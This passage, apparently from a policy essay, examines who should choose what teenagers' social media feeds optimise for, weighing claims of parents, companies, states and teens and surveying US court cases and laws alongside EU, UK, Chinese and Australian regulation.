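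| Parent | Knows the child's history and temperament, but may see little of the feed | Usually love, sometimes mixed with fear or a wish to pass on particular values | The child can't choose another parent, and the state intervenes only in serious cases |
| Company | Knows how millions of people behave on the app, but little about any one child's life | Revenue, and concern for its reputation | Answers to shareholders, courts and regulators |
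| State | Can fund research and demand data, but can't judge each family's situation | Public welfare, mixed with electoral advantage | Answers to courts and to voters, who include very few minors |

No claimant is best on all three counts, so it makes more sense to divide the authority than to give it all to one. Lord Fraser thought that parents are the best judges of a child's welfare in the vast majority of cases. That is plausible for judging whether a particular 13-year-old copes badly with horror stories, but much less so for judging whether a three-month survey measures anxiety better than a daily one. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) also argues that parents have significantly fewer rights over their children than people generally think.

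The teenager has the strongest claim to choose the goal, because she knows what is bothering her. The company is best placed to find out which posts serve that goal, but the way it makes money makes it the least suitable party to choose the goal itself. The state can make companies disclose their targets and show that they work, which no family can do, but it is too remote to decide whether a particular boy should see more of his friends' posts or sleep longer. A parent's claim is strongest where it depends on knowing the child, and it weakens as the child gets older.

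In *The New Law of the Child*, Dailey and Rosenbury argue that the law should promote a wide range of children's interests, including those they have now, as children. They object to treating the law on children mainly as a question of which adults have control. Their objection is useful in debates about feeds, where parents' groups, companies and legislators can spend years disputing each other's powers before anyone asks teenagers what they use the apps for.

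### When parent and child disagree

Suppose a 15-year-old boy thinks he may be gay, and his father has said he would throw a gay son out of the house. The boy watches a few videos by gay teenagers, and the app recommends more. If his father can block the subject, the boy may lose his only source of reassurance. If the app sends parents a weekly list of their child's interests, his father could find out and throw him out, which could be far worse for him than anything in the videos.

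A parent's claim is even weaker when the child is looking for information about abuse and the parent is the abuser. The usual reason for trusting parents, that they know the child and want what is best, no longer applies. Lord Fraser similarly wrote that parents who had deliberately abandoned their responsibilities shouldn't be able to reappear just to veto their daughter's treatment. The health department had warned that without confidentiality some girls would not seek advice at all. A teenager who expects their parents to receive a report has the same reason not to look for information.

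A company usually can't tell a dangerous parent from a worried one. A mother may want to block sexual content because an adult stranger has been sending it to her daughter. She has good reason to want to be informed, and a rule against informing any parent would make it harder for her to help.

A reasonable compromise would let parents of younger teenagers limit hours, contact with strangers and explicit material, but not block factual information about abuse, health or sexuality, or receive reports that reveal their child's interest in it. This is close to the position of the Committee on the Rights of the Child, which says that content controls should only keep harmful material from children, not restrict their access to information. Companies should also be careful with recommendations. If a teenager who isn't out shares a tablet with his family, a feed full of coming-out stories could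 expose him, so he might be safer if the stories appeared only when he searched for them.

Requiring parental permission for recommendations would give the boy's father control over more than one subject. California has such a law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that it violates teenagers' own right to free speech (Mackey, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, 2026).

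### What young people say they want

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,391 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2024 for its 2025 report *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health*. Of these teenagers, 48% said social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14% said it had a mostly negative effect on them personally. People who want to restrict feeds could quote the first figure, and their opponents the second. Both figures could be accurate if teenagers see a few friends doing badly, but teenagers may also be repeating what they hear from adults or underestimating the effects on themselves. The survey also found that 45% thought they spent too much time on social media.

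In 2025 the British standards body BSI polled 1,293 people aged 16 to 21. Half said they would support a digital curfew restricting access to certain apps and sites after 10pm, and 46% said they would rather be young in a world without the internet. Those who supported a curfew did not necessarily want one for themselves, and many of those polled were adults who may not have expected it to apply to them. But the result fits the British government's 2026 study of restrictions, in which families found a night-time curfew easier to keep to than a daily time limit.

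Participatory research collects more detailed views, but from less representative groups. The Committee on the Rights of the Child consulted 709 children in 28 countries before writing its general comment. Some wanted governments, companies and teachers to help them deal with untrustworthy information. One said, "I would like to obtain clarity about what really happens with my data".

There is decent evidence that many young people want some limits, particularly at night, but much less about what they want a feed to rank for, because the two large surveys asked about harm, time and access. A better question would state the tradeoff, such as "Would you like to see fewer posts about anxiety, even if that meant missing some from your friends?" Companies could put such questions to thousands of teenagers in an afternoon. They would also need to survey 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds separately,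 because an average across the whole group could hide the differences by age that matter here.

### Whether later gratitude can justify the feed

Parents sometimes tell children that they will be grateful one day, and a company could say the same. Suppose a feed shows a 13-year-old girl less gaming and more music because a model predicts that this will make her happier. At 25 she plays in an orchestra and is glad the feed changed. But she might have become a game designer if the feed had stayed the same, and been just as glad of that. Since she could end up grateful for either feed, the company can't use her later gratitude to decide which one to show her.

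Later approval of a wellbeing target is harder to interpret for children than for adults. An adult can compare the result of a year of wellbeing ranking with what she wanted before it began. A 13-year-old may have had few settled aims, and the feed may have helped form the ones she later judges it by. If Millum is right that respecting autonomy means respecting what people decide at the time, her approval at 25 can't show that the company respected her choices at 13, although the company may still have acted well.

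Some gratitude of this kind still counts. Most adults are glad that someone made them learn to read, and reading helps them judge their own upbringing, including through books that attack compulsory schooling. A feed that introduced a teenager to several sides of an argument might have some of the same value, but one that kept her calm by removing every argument would leave her less able to say what was wrong with the feed.

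Regret is better evidence than gratitude about whether a feed was good for people, because those who wish it had left them alone feel that way even though it helped shape the standards they judge it by. A company could ask people in their twenties who used its app as teenagers what they regret, and compare groups that had different feeds. It should try hard to reach people who left the app, since they may be the least grateful.

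Later gratitude is most convincing as a justification when the intervention prevented a serious harm. Franklin-Hall observes that when an adult behaves irrationally, we usually think interference is justified only if the person would welcome it when thinking clearly, and that we seldom interfere just to improve someone's character. Almost any adult would be glad that, when they were 14, a feed stopped showing them content that encouraged them to starve themselves. We can predict that without knowing what sort of adult a teenager will become.

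### Strength training at 13, 15 and 17

Leo, a hypothetical teenager, loves strength-training videos and sees 300 posts a day. If the feed ranked only by engagement, 120 of them would be about lifting weights. His mother wants him to see none, and the platform allows at most three in every 20 posts, or 45 a day. The dispute is about whether Leo should see 120, 45 or none.

Some of the videos teach technique, and the American Academy of Pediatrics considers strength training generally safe for young people with proper instruction and supervision. Others show extreme physiques or promote supplements, and could make a boy dislike his own body. Leo has no history of an eating disorder. The table is my best attempt to apply each standard at three ages.

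| Age | Best interests | Competence | Open future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Keep the technique videos, cut most of the others, and find out why his mother objects | He can understand the limit, but probably not how a year of these videos may affect him, so his mother can set a lower one | Keep the limit so that other interests have room, but don't remove the subject |
| 15 | Much the same, with more weight on his reasons, such as wanting to make the rugby team | He can probably choose training as a goal and understand the limit, so his mother's role is mainly to advise | Keep the limit, and check that his older interests still appear |
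| 17 | Follow his wishes unless there are signs of harm | Let him lift the limit once he understands what it is for | Let him specialise, as long as he can easily reset the feed |

None of the three standards supports a complete ban in Leo's case, whatever his age. If Leo is 13, his mother could reasonably ask for a limit of one post in 20, which is 15 a day, and the platform should tell him that she has done so and why. She would have a better case for a ban if a doctor had advised it, or if Leo had started buying supplements with his lunch money.

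The standards conflict most at 17. Suppose Leo fully understands the limit, switches it off, and begins skipping meals to look leaner. The competence standard still favours leaving the choice to him, unless an eating disorder has begun to distort his judgement about food and his body. The best-interests standard favours restoring the limit. The open-future standard gives little guidance, because a serious illness and a habit of letting other people overrule him could each close off many options.

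Leo's mother is more likely than the platform to notice that he is skipping meals, and she can talk to him about it or take him to a doctor. The platform can detect only that he is watching more videos about getting lean. It could show him fewer of them for a while, tell him it has done so, and suggest where he could get help. It shouldn't report him to his mother based on a guess, though the case for telling her would be considerably stronger if he were 13.

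## How American courts and legislatures have divided the choice

If Leo used Instagram in the United States, his mother's say over his feed would depend on his age and where they lived. A 2024 California law lets parents decide whether a minor may have a personalised feed. Another California law, due to take effect in January 2027, takes that decision away from parents until the child is 16. In New Mexico, a court capped minors' hours and left the ranking to Meta. A settlement between Meta and 48 other states gives teenagers the option of a chronological feed.

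A ruling on 5 August 2026 let California enforce its 2024 law, and the other three decisions followed within about five weeks. All four affect who could choose a wellbeing target, though none was about one.

### What *Moody v. NetChoice* left open

The First Amendment to the American constitution stops the government from restricting speech, and courts treat an editor's choice of what to publish as speech. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In 1995 it held that Massachusetts couldn't force parade organisers to include a group whose message they didn't want to convey.

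*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases, brought by a trade group whose members include Meta and YouTube, back to the lower courts. But the majority said that Facebook and YouTube are expressing themselves when they apply their content rules to their main feeds. In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform is expressing itself when its algorithm just shows each person whatever it predicts they will like.

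Most feeds combine content rules with this kind of ranking. So *Moody* protects the rules but leaves open whether the ranking is speech. A wellbeing term would usually be part of the ranking.

### Parental consent under SB 976

California's 2024 law, SB 976, restricts "addictive feeds". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), these are feeds that select or prioritise users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. A company may not provide one to anyone it knows is a minor without "verifiable parental consent". It must also let parents limit their child's time on such feeds, with the limit set by default to one hour a day, and let them switch the child to a feed that uses no personal information except age.

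The definition of an addictive feed depends on the data the feed uses, not its aim. A feed that learned which posts calmed a 15-year-old and showed her more of them would meet the definition, even if she used it for only ten minutes a day.

The law exempts things a user has "expressly and unambiguously" asked for, such as posts by a particular creator. A teenager can therefore follow a friend or block a dieting account without involving her parents. But if she typed "help me feel less anxious" into a tool like Bonsai, she would probably need a parent's permission for the resulting feed, because she would have named a goal rather than a post or a creator.

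Parents don't choose the target either. A mother can refuse personalisation or change the hours, but if she agrees to personalisation, the company decides what the feed ranks for. She might expect more football and fewer horror clips, while the company puts more weight on comments. She consents to the use of her child's data, not to a target, and the law doesn't require her child's assent.

### The feed as a mirror

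NetChoice challenged SB 976 as a whole and failed to block its rules on feeds, first before Judge Edward Davila in 2024 and then in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) reports that the appeals court criticised NetChoice for not building an adequate factual record. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, supported the law in both courts. The appeals judges described a spectrum of feeds, from those that express "a platform's unique message to the world" to those that reflect "users' revealed preferences". A feed's place on it depends on its design, so each company had to bring its own case.

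Meta, TikTok and Google sued California over SB 976 in November 2025. Meta (2025) argued that the law stopped it from curating for teenagers the kind of compilation that the Supreme Court had protected in *Moody*. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*, Google claimed in its complaint a right to express its view of what is "relevant, valuable, and appropriate" for each user.

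Davila refused to block the rules while the cases continue. The companies had described their message to each user as roughly "we think you will find this interesting". He replied that they leave the decision about what is interesting to models trained on users' data, so a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

Davila contrasted this with content rules. When YouTube bans videos that promote voter suppression, people at YouTube have judged such videos harmful, and the ban applies regardless of what a user likes to watch. Davila wrote that these rules carry a "moral valence". Recommending cat videos to a user does not reflect a judgment by YouTube's board that cats are good. California's lawyers compared a feed to a sentence with a blank. The company says it will show a user whatever is interesting, and the user's data fills in the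 blank. When a company bans nudity, people at the company have filled in the blank.

The mirror is a misleading description of how feeds work, because the same user with the same habits will see different posts if engineers lower the weight on replies, as X did. Davila knew that people set the companies' objectives, including engagement, but he answered that choosing such an objective doesn't convey a message. This is more plausible, since a shop that stays open all night has made a decision about its customers without saying anything to them.

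The claim that a feed only reflects its users' choices is usually a defense of the feed. In this case the state made the claim and the companies denied it, because the Constitution gives companies rights as editors that they wouldn't have if they only reflected users' choices.

The ruling is preliminary, and Davila wrote that further evidence could still show that the rules are unconstitutional. The companies soon asked for another pause. MediaPost's *California Blasts Platforms' Bid To Block Algo Restrictions* (2026) quotes California Attorney General Rob Bonta arguing that the law serves the state's "paramount interest" in children's health and wellbeing. The court refused again, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

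### Whether the law stops teenagers from finding things

The companies also argued that SB 976 violates their users' right to receive information, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation likewise objects on behalf of teenagers. YouTube has about 20 billion videos, so a teenager who must rely on search may never find the ones she would value.

The companies relied on a case that Playboy won in 2000. In that case, most cable operators had complied with a federal law by not carrying sexually explicit channels for two-thirds of the day, so nobody could watch them during those hours. Davila answered that the law the companies challenged removes nothing and that minors can still search. New York and other states added in their *Brief for the States of New York et al. as Amici Curiae* that platforms may still recommend anything that responds to a user's deliberate action.

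These replies work well for a teenager who knows what she is looking for, but are weaker for one who has never heard of an anxiety disorder and would have recognised herself in a stranger's account of one. She could still come across that account through people she follows, but SB 976 makes this less likely. The law also lets her parents restore the recommendations, though this is little help if she can't talk to them.

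Supporters of the law reply that recommendations were never designed to inform her. Davila quoted EPIC's *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars* (2026), which argues that the systems "are designed to evaluate users, not messages" and so don't take account of what the posts mean. Children's Advocacy Institute (2026), Fairplay for Kids and the Organization for Social Media Safety also filed a joint brief supporting the state. EPIC's argument gives a reason to think the company has no message to protect, but the teenager may still lose something, because a video can be useful to her even if the system chose it without understanding it.

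### New Mexico's limits on hours

A day after Davila's ruling, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court held that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered remedies lasting five years. Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment, on top of the $375 million in penalties that a jury had set. For users under 18 in New Mexico, it must also:

- cap use at 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram;
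- stop most push notifications from 10pm to 7am, and during school hours in term time;
- hide the number of likes on posts unless a parent agrees to show it.

The court wrote that its measures on problematic use were largely Meta's own proposals, so the company had a good deal of influence over its own restrictions. The monthly cap averages three hours a day over 30 days, but it would allow a teenager to spend nine hours a day on the apps for ten days.

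The state had also asked for changes to Meta's algorithms, but the court ordered none. It forbade Meta from recommending minors' accounts to adults they aren't connected with, but did not change how Meta ranks posts. It called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" and compared them to putting a factory into receivership to reduce its pollution.

The court also thought the changes would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. It was also worried about competition, because autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendations are common across the industry but Meta was the only company in court. It therefore thought legislatures or governments should set the rules for these features.

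The New Mexico court's view of the First Amendment is hard to reconcile with Davila's. He thought that limiting personalisation didn't affect the companies' expression, while the court thought that changing the algorithm would directly alter how Meta displays content. The cases do differ, because SB 976 restricts the data a company can use, whereas New Mexico wanted a court to intervene in the design of a ranking system. But if Davila is right that ranking by behaviour isn't expression, the court's constitutional worry was at least partly misplaced.

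The state also asked for a child safety monitor, but the court refused. A factory monitor normally checks whether known pollutants are within set limits. The court objected that the child safety monitor would be like one who also decides which pollutants to test for, what levels are acceptable, and whether the factory should make a different product. For a wellbeing feed, one official would choose the target, the proxy and how much engagement could be lost. The court may still appoint a monitor for a specific requirement if the parties keep fighting over it.

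A state could meet the complaint about vagueness by setting a measurable standard. For instance, it could require that after six months a random sample of teenagers using the feed has average anxiety scores no higher than those of a comparison group without personalised ranking. This would define compliance, but somebody would still have to justify the choice of anxiety, the questionnaire and the six months, and the constitutional objection would remain.

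The court chose to educate users rather than change the ranking. New users under 18 will see a screen every day for their first 30 days, about topics such as how feeds can draw people into "rabbit holes" and how to reset their recommendations. The state can edit these screens and must approve them. Few people adjust their settings, so the effect on what teenagers see may be small, although a daily reminder is harder to miss than a settings page.

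### Working out who is a minor

All these rules depend on knowing how old users are. The New Mexico court called age verification "the key" to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents, but explained that it couldn't order much of it because users near 13 usually lack the driving licence or purchase history that users near 18 often have, and a federal privacy law restricts what companies may collect from children under 13. The court rejected the state's suggestions as unreasonable, including a proposal to have children establish their age before a judge. Meta must instead improve its age estimates and treat users of uncertain age as younger until they prove otherwise.

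The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, object to age checks partly because adults have to give up private information too. Treating users of uncertain age as minors is less intrusive than demanding identification from everyone, but some adults will still have to prove their age to get their usual feed back. Separate rules for 13, 16 and 18 would suit teenagers' growing abilities better than a single cut-off, but would require more age checks.

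### What Meta agreed to with the other states

A separate trial against Meta began in federal court in California on 18 August. Eight days later, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a settlement on behalf of a bipartisan group of 51 attorneys general. The settlement covers 48 states, Washington, D.C., and some territories, according to Newsday. The two states not included are New Mexico, which had its own case, and Florida, whose attorney general stayed out because he thought the terms were too weak and called the payouts "peanuts".

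AEI's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* lists the settlement's main changes. Teenagers get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined. By default, they can't use either app between midnight and 6am. Meta also turns off push notifications during school hours unless a supervising parent changes the setting, and it must offer teenagers a chronological feed without personalisation. Meta (2026) says "teens can't turn off" the daily limits.

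The two-hour daily limit allows teenagers at most 60 hours in a 30-day month, compared with 90 in New Mexico, and they can't save unused time for the weekend. The attorneys general and Meta negotiated these figures. No trial has shown that two hours a day is better for a 17-year-old than one hour or three, though it may well be sensible.

Of the four decisions, only the settlement gives teenagers a formal choice about the feed itself. A 15-year-old can pick Meta's ranking or a chronological one, but she can't ask for a feed that helps her sleep or keep up with friends. If she keeps the personalised feed, as most people keep the default, Meta decides what it ranks for. The Sensitive Aggregate Content category comes closer to regulating what she sees, but it covers only certain subjects.

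Meta is also holding back about $5.3 billion until Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks. This condition addresses the New Mexico court's concern about competition, since Meta would lose less if its rivals faced the same limits. It gives the states a financial reason to press Google and TikTok to accept terms that neither company negotiated. If they succeed, a compromise designed to end one lawsuit could become the standard for most American teenagers, whether or not it was the best available.

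### California's ban for under-16s

California's legislature soon went further with AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Sues California Attorney General Bonta Over AB 1709 Ban* (2026) describes the law's terms as they appear in Meta's complaint. Platforms may not give users under 16 a personalised feed or autoplay, and must delete those users' accounts unless they can offer accounts without these features. The attorney general can add features to the list by regulation. Rijo's *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (2026) reports fines of up to $50,000 for each affected minor.

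If SB 976 continues to apply alongside the ban, a Californian will have no personalised feed at 15, one only with a parent's permission at 16, and a free choice at 18. Control would pass gradually from the state to the parent and then to the user, but the teenager's agreement would have no legal effect until she was an adult.

AB 1709 also rules out personalised wellbeing feeds for this age group. There is no direct evidence yet that such feeds help minors, so teenagers may not be losing much. But unless regulators allow an exception for research, companies couldn't run a trial on Californians aged 13 to 15 to find out whether the feeds help. Companies could still rank posts for wellbeing without personalising the feed, for example by showing every 14-year-old fewer posts about extreme diets.

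Meta, Google and TikTok sued on 4 November. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) reports that they accuse the state of overriding both their editorial discretion and parents' choices. A year earlier, Google had complained that SB 976 stopped minors from discovering content without a parent's permission. Google can consistently make both complaints if it thinks the state should not intervene, but together they make it hard to believe that the companies' main concern is parental authority.

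EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* argues that the new lawsuits mostly repeat claims that Davila rejected in August. That seems right about the companies' own speech. The argument about users is somewhat stronger this time, because SB 976 lets families choose to have recommendations and AB 1709 doesn't. Rijo also reports that Meta thinks its own two-hour limit is better than the ban. But they address different problems, since the limit doesn't change what a teenager sees during those two hours and the ban doesn't restrict how long she spends on a chronological feed.

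The table shows who makes three of the main choices under each decision.

| Decision | Whether a minor gets a personalised feed | What that feed ranks for | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 976 | The parent | The company | The parent, starting from one hour a day on the personalised feed |
| New Mexico judgment | Meta | Meta | The court, at 90 hours a month |
| Settlement | The teenager, who can choose a chronological feed | Meta | The states and Meta, at two hours a day |
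| AB 1709 | The legislature, which forbids it under 16 | Nobody, since there is no such feed | Not covered by the ban |

Where the law still allows a personalised feed, the company decides what the feed is for. Courts and legislators have concentrated on hours, notifications and data, which are easier to define than wellbeing and raise fewer constitutional problems.

### An inference about wellbeing feeds and free speech

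None of these courts ruled on a feed that ranks posts by a stated view of what is good for people. The reasoning of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suggests that if a company ranks posts by its own view of what is good, its feed may count as its own expression, which would make it harder for a state to regulate than a feed that follows users' behaviour. This is an inference, not something the court held.

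Suppose Instagram announced that teenagers are better off reading about recovery from eating disorders than looking at extremely thin bodies, and ranked posts accordingly for everyone under 18. People at the company would have chosen the wellbeing target themselves. Their judgement would apply regardless of what a user liked to watch, and it would clearly have moral content. Davila accepted that demoting posts a company disfavours can be expression, just as removing them can. A law that forced Instagram to rank the two kinds of post equally would resemble the Texas law in *Moody*, which made platforms promote posts they objected to.

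YouTube's case tests this inference well because YouTube already claims to aim at more than engagement. Its vice president of engineering told the court that its recommendations are "optimized for long-term user satisfaction" and predict what each person will find valuable. In MediaPost's *Platforms Press To Halt California Ban On Recommendations*, Google calls the recommendations YouTube's "own editorial judgments". Davila wasn't persuaded, and he used satisfaction as evidence against YouTube. He reasoned that favouring cat videos on principle would make some users less satisfied and so undermine YouTube's own objective.

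A company can't make its feed count as speech just by giving the objective an admirable name. If the objective is "satisfaction", data about what each user likes still determines which posts the feed favors. Whether the feed is speech seems to depend on whether the company itself judges some posts to be better than others.

The theory of wellbeing behind a target could therefore affect its legal status. A feed based on a desire theory would give users what they want, or would want on reflection, and Davila would probably say it just reflects their preferences more accurately. It is less clear whether a feed that predicts which posts will leave each user calm counts as expression. The company has decided that calm matters, but a model picks the posts, much as it does when the goal is engagement. A feed based on an objective list has the strongest claim to be expression, because its designers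 hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them.

If this is right, the law gives the most protection to the feeds that are hardest to defend ethically. A company would have a weak free speech claim if it asked a 17-year-old for her own goals and ranked posts to suit them, but a strong claim if it imposed a contested view of friendship on her. This result is strange but not absurd, because the First Amendment limits what governments may do to speakers, even when those speakers are wrong or disrespectful.

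Companies may not gain much from this in practice. A token wellbeing term probably wouldn't help, because Davila rejected the idea that some content moderation makes a whole feed expressive, and a feed with a tiny λ would still be mostly a prediction of engagement. SB 976 could apply even to an expressive feed, because it restricts the use of personal data rather than any message. In a 2011 case, drug companies had used data on doctors' prescriptions to tailor their marketing. Davila distinguished social media feeds from this marketing, which was already speech. An expressive feed that relied on teenagers' data would be closer to the 2011 case, and a court would have to decide whether the state had a good enough reason to restrict it.

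The inference also depends on Davila's distinction surviving on appeal. If higher courts agree with New Mexico that changes to ranking generally threaten free speech, engagement feeds will have much the same protection as feeds based on a stated view of what is good, and a company will gain little by announcing such a view.

Claiming a feed as speech could also expose a company to liability. In 2024 a federal appeals court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. It held that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok from certain claims, because the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity. That court's decisions don't bind courts in California or New Mexico, though the New Mexico court found this one persuasive. A company that told one court its wellbeing feed was its own speech could expect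 an injured teenager's family to cite that statement in another court to argue that Section 230 doesn't protect the company.

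## Standards that governments outside the United States set for young people's feeds

Few other countries protect free speech as strictly as the First Amendment does, so their governments are freer to tell a company what a young person's feed should do. They can forbid something harmful, such as recommending posts that encourage self-harm; require something beneficial, such as showing ten-year-olds more science videos; or specify who chooses, for instance by giving a 16-year-old a switch that turns off personalisation. The European Union, the United Kingdom, China and Australia all combine these approaches, but only China has gone far in requiring beneficial content.

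### The European Union

Under Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms that minors can use must ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for them. The article also bans showing minors ads based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things about someone, such as their interests. Safety here mostly means the absence of harm, and the article sets no positive aim for a feed.

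Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. A 15-year-old in Lyon can therefore opt out of Instagram's profiling-based recommendations without asking a parent, but she can't choose what the recommender predicts.

Few people seem to use this option. The Next Web's *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* reports that the industry takes the low use as proof that people don't want it. People may also skip it because it is too much trouble. When Instagram brought back chronological feeds in 2022, users had to select one each time. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users make a lasting choice.

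The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. They aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with article 28. Under the guidelines, platforms that recommend posts to minors should give priority to explicit signals, such as choosing a topic, answering a survey or reporting a post, over implicit ones, such as clicks and viewing time.

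Suppose a 14-year-old watches a dieting video for forty seconds, then taps "not interested". An engagement feed might treat the forty seconds as better evidence of what she wants, but under the guidelines the tap should count for more. This is a sensible response to users acting on impulse, but most people give few explicit signals, and platforms will want to predict the rest. Meta already surveys some viewers about videos and predicts everyone else's answers. The survey answers are explicit signals, but it is unclear whether a prediction about a teenager who never saw the survey should count as one too.

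The guidelines also recommend letting minors reset their feeds completely and permanently. A reset clears what the platform has learned about a teenager's interests but doesn't change the ranking formula. If the formula still gives viewing time a high weight, a few late nights of watching dieting videos could bring them back into the feed.

The Commission wants platforms to avoid recommending content to minors that could put them at risk, particularly when they see it repeatedly. Its examples include posts that promote dieting or unrealistic standards of beauty, and posts that glorify or trivialise anxiety or depression. This category is narrower than the American settlement's Sensitive Aggregate Content, which includes first-person accounts of distress. A frank post about living with anxiety, like post B in the earlier example, neither glorifies nor trivialises the condition.

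In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaks the Act. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these might harm users' physical and mental wellbeing, including minors'. TikTok disputed the findings. The Commission said TikTok would need to adapt its recommender, which is the kind of change the New Mexico court refused to order.

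In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a resolution, which has no legal force, calling for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors. Such a ban would restrict what a feed can be optimised for, whereas California's laws restrict the data it can use. Under the ban, a company could still, at least in principle, personalise a teenager's feed to help her sleep.

### The United Kingdom

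Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote the Children's Code, which companies have had to follow since September 2021. It covers online services that under-18s are likely to use. Under the code, companies should make the child's best interests a primary consideration when they design these services. This standard comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

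The code doesn't set a ranking target for children's best interests, so one company could decide that those interests require more sleep and another closer friendships. The company makes this judgement first, and the regulator can then challenge it.

Under the code, companies shouldn't use children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing. They should switch profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to, and may use it only if they protect children from its harmful effects. A company that wanted to personalise every 15-year-old's feed for calm would struggle to show a compelling reason without running a trial. It might instead argue that personalisation is part of its core service, since the code doesn't require a privacy setting for data that a service can't work without.

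The code encourages some steering. Companies should not nudge children into giving up privacy, but they can use nudges that support children's health and wellbeing, such as prompts to take a break. In March 2025 the regulator began investigating how TikTok uses 13- to 17-year-olds' data to recommend content to them, so it treats ranking as a matter for data protection law.

The Online Safety Act 2023 deals with harmful content. Since July 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, has had codes of practice that companies can follow to meet their duties to children. If a platform's recommender poses enough risk, the platform should:

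- keep posts out of children's feeds if they are likely to be pornographic or to encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders;
- give less prominence to other posts that are likely to be harmful, such as bullying and violent content;
- on large services, let children say that they don't want to see more of something.

Because platforms should act on posts that are only likely to be harmful, they will sometimes hide useful ones. Ofcom has also identified posts that promote depression or hopelessness as harmful to children, so a bleak but honest account of anxiety could easily be ranked lower. The feedback button gives children some influence over individual posts, but the company still chooses the order of the rest.

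In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), Lisa Nandy, the British minister responsible for digital policy, said of technology that "we are not neutral" and that government should "enable and empower" people as well as protect them. The measures she announced would stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images. Preventing that harm is a good reason for a law, but it doesn't empower children in the way Nandy described. Ministers may well find it easier to agree on what children shouldn't see than on what would empower children.

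### China

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, use all three approaches. Platforms may not push content to minors that could lead them to copy unsafe behaviour or pick up bad habits, and may not use algorithms to get them addicted. Users can delete the tags a platform uses to describe them and switch off personalised recommendations, an option that article 38 began to require of the largest platforms in Europe more than a year later.

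China's rules also require platforms to promote what the government considers good for users. Platforms must make it easy for minors to get information that benefits their physical and mental health. For users of every age, they must promote "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", officials' term for uplifting content in line with the government's messages.

"Minor mode" makes this more detailed. It is a setting for phones, apps and app stores that parents can turn on and manage. In August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft guidelines with recommended content for five age groups and daily time limits:

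| Age | Content to recommend | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | Nursery rhymes and early learning, mainly as audio, for parents and children to share | 40 minutes |
| 3 to 7 | Early learning | 40 minutes |
| 8 to 11 | General knowledge, life skills and entertainment with positive guidance | 1 hour |
| 12 to 15 | The same, along with suitable news | 1 hour |
| 16 and 17 | Healthy, uplifting content suited to their understanding | 2 hours |

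The draft also blocked use from 10pm to 6am, though parents could lift the limits. The final guidelines, issued in November 2024, also sort content by age and let parents manage usage time.

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had already built something similar. In 2021 it began placing users it knew to be under 14 in a youth mode that limited them to 40 minutes a day and showed them science experiments, museum exhibits and scenery. The government's categories restrict which posts can appear, but Douyin's engineers still need a formula to rank them.

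### Australia

Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms such as Instagram and TikTok to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts, and parents can't consent to an exception. The Premier of South Australia, whose state produced the model for the law, cited concern about children's mental health, wellbeing and development. The law restricts who can have an account but sets no wellbeing target for platforms.

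Enforcement has been difficult. In April 2026 the online safety regulator was considering court action against Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for not doing enough (Fortune, 2026). On 1 July the lower house passed a bill to strengthen enforcement (Digital Policy Alert, *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*, 2026). A 14-year-old who keeps her account by lying about her age may be less protected than before, because the platform will give her a feed meant for someone older.

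In September the Australian government published a draft of a second law, the Digital Duty of Care. In their announcement, *My feed, My Way*, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells promised that platforms would notify new and existing users and ask them to choose their default feed. Users over 16 could choose personalised recommendations or a feed of the friends and creators they follow. The ministers presented this as "giving people control" rather than government control.

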